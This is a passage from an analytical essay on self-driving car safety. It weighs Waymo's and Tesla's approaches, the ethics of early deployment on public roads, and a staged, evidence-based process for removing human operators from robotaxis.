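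On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven ten million autonomous miles. Kothari could not establish in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* whether this total included supervised driving. If it did not, the driverless fleet must have averaged about a million miles a week since mid-October, roughly three times its pace in the preceding weeks. Even if all ten million miles were driverless, the total would be less than Waymo drives in three weeks.

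### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

In August 2026, Waymo described improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver as a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until climbers reach it and see the real one beyond. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* treats this as a criticism of Tesla, which trains its software on data from cars that customers supervise. Some premises of Waymo's argument are stronger than others.

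The first claim, that a human in the car hides problems, is well supported. Drivers take over before some errors develop, and nobody records the errors that pass unnoticed. A driver may also slow down before a difficult junction, so the software never has to deal with it.

Waymo adds that simulation can't fill the gap, because it may also smooth over unfamiliar situations. This is plausible for situations nobody has thought of. But Waymo relies heavily on simulation itself, and it had no driverless miles before its first driverless trip, so it had to justify that trip with evidence from supervised driving, closed courses and simulation. Its premise can therefore only be that some problems will remain when the human leaves, not that such evidence is worthless.

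A further premise is that a driverless system has to be purpose-built. Waymo's cars have several kinds of sensor and a separate path checker, whereas Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network that turns their images directly into driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, says that purely "end-to-end" systems of this kind did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. This is evidence about the systems Waymo tried, and a competitor might build a better one. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start.

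Tesla's case begins with the size of its fleet. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about 100 times in ten billion supervised miles and fewer than three times in Waymo's 271 million. If Tesla can find those events in its data and train its software on them, its cars may learn to handle rare situations sooner.

The argument also holds only if what the software learns under supervision carries over to driving alone, and if Tesla can tell when the software is ready. A large fleet helps much less with this. Ten billion miles contain many rare events, but for each one Tesla has to work out whether the software or the driver kept the car safe.

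By late 2026, Tesla had shown that a company can start with driver assistance and later run cars with nobody in them. But its driverless record is still too short, and its service too slow and limited, to show that this approach produces a car as safe as Waymo's. Electrek reports that some supporters expect Tesla's software to work almost everywhere soon and overtake Waymo, but it found no clear evidence that this was happening.

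### Learning on public roads

Developers can also defend early deployment by arguing that it might save lives. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they are much safer. Waymo cites the study on its safety page to explain why it does not wait for perfection, and summarises the study as finding that early deployment prevents more harm.

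A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year in the traffic that automated cars could replace. One company releases cars that cause 900 deaths in the first year, and experience reduces yearly deaths by 100 each year until they reach 100. Another waits five years, then releases cars that cause 100 deaths a year. Over nine years, the first approach leads to 4,500 deaths and the second to 5,400.

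If the early cars are more dangerous than people and cause 1,200 deaths in the first year, the same rate of learning leads to a total of 7,200 deaths. If they cause 900 deaths in the first year but never improve, the total is 8,100. Early release therefore saves lives in this example only if the cars are safe enough at the start and improve quickly with experience on the road.

The first condition is hard to check. Kalra and Paddock's calculation implies that a developer would need billions of miles of driving to show a small reduction in deaths. If the early cars rely on supervising drivers, the starting figure also depends on how many errors those drivers miss. Tesla would have to show that its customers are safer supervising the software than driving similar cars themselves.

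People outside the car also share the risk without agreeing to it. A Tesla owner chooses to use Full Self-Driving, but Elaine Herzberg did not choose to take part in Uber's test. Human drivers, including learners, put bystanders at risk too, though most countries require learners to be supervised. Pedestrians have little reason to object to an automated car that is safer for them from its first day. They have a much stronger objection if a developer exposes them to extra danger now in the hope of saving other people later.

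Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability. They also want regulators to review the results at planned intervals and change the rules as they learn. Such a programme would let a public authority set the limits and stop a test that went badly, though it would not obtain each pedestrian's consent.

### Taking the operator out in stages

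A developer can limit the danger by removing the operator gradually. The following sequence is one way to connect each step to evidence.

| Stage | Role of the human | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | An operator corrects the software | A measured miss rate, and an estimate of how often the software alone would crash |
| Operator as extra protection | An operator can intervene, but the safety case no longer relies on it | A software-only crash rate below the local human benchmark, and successful tests of the car's own fallback |
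| Small driverless service | Nobody is aboard, and the cars stay on slow, familiar streets | Crashes and near misses no more frequent than predicted, and safe behaviour when remote staff don't answer |
| Expansion | Nobody is aboard | The relevant tests again for each new kind of road, weather or major software update |

The operator's miss rate matters at the first stage because bystanders depend on the operator. The developer can measure it by introducing errors on a closed course without warning, after a long period of faultless driving. As calculated earlier, if the operator caught all of 299 errors, that would support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, at least for those kinds of error. A low miss rate justifies continuing the test but does not show whether the software can drive alone.

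If engineers review two million supervised miles and find no software error that would have injured anyone, the upper limit on the software-only rate is 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, well below the benchmark of 3.77 for Waymo's cities. If their review catches only three-quarters of such errors, the limit rises to 2. For serious injuries, the benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, and even a perfect review would have to cover about 14 million miles without finding an error to bring the limit down to that level. Few developers will have that many miles on unchanged software, so most will have to rely partly on simulations and tests of dangerous situations.

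Before removing the operator, the developer should also disable sensors, computers, brakes and steering motors on a closed course and let the car respond without help. The tests should include problems that could disable both a main part and its backup. On public roads, operators should still intervene whenever they are in doubt, even though each intervention makes the software harder to judge.

The developer then checks its predictions by running a small driverless service. Suppose it expects two minor crashes in the first million miles and the cars have eight. If the prediction were right, eight or more crashes would happen in only about one in 900 such trials, so the simulations probably missed something. The developer should decide in advance what result would stop the expansion, because bad results will be tempting to explain away once the service has customers.

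Tesla's robotaxis also began with human monitors and later drove without them. But Tesla's safety report covers only the period after the monitors left, so it can't show what evidence justified removing them. If a later update makes the software worse, Tesla could put drivers back in its Model Y robotaxis. It couldn't do that in a Cybercab without a steering wheel, so it would have to restrict where those cars drive or take them off the road.
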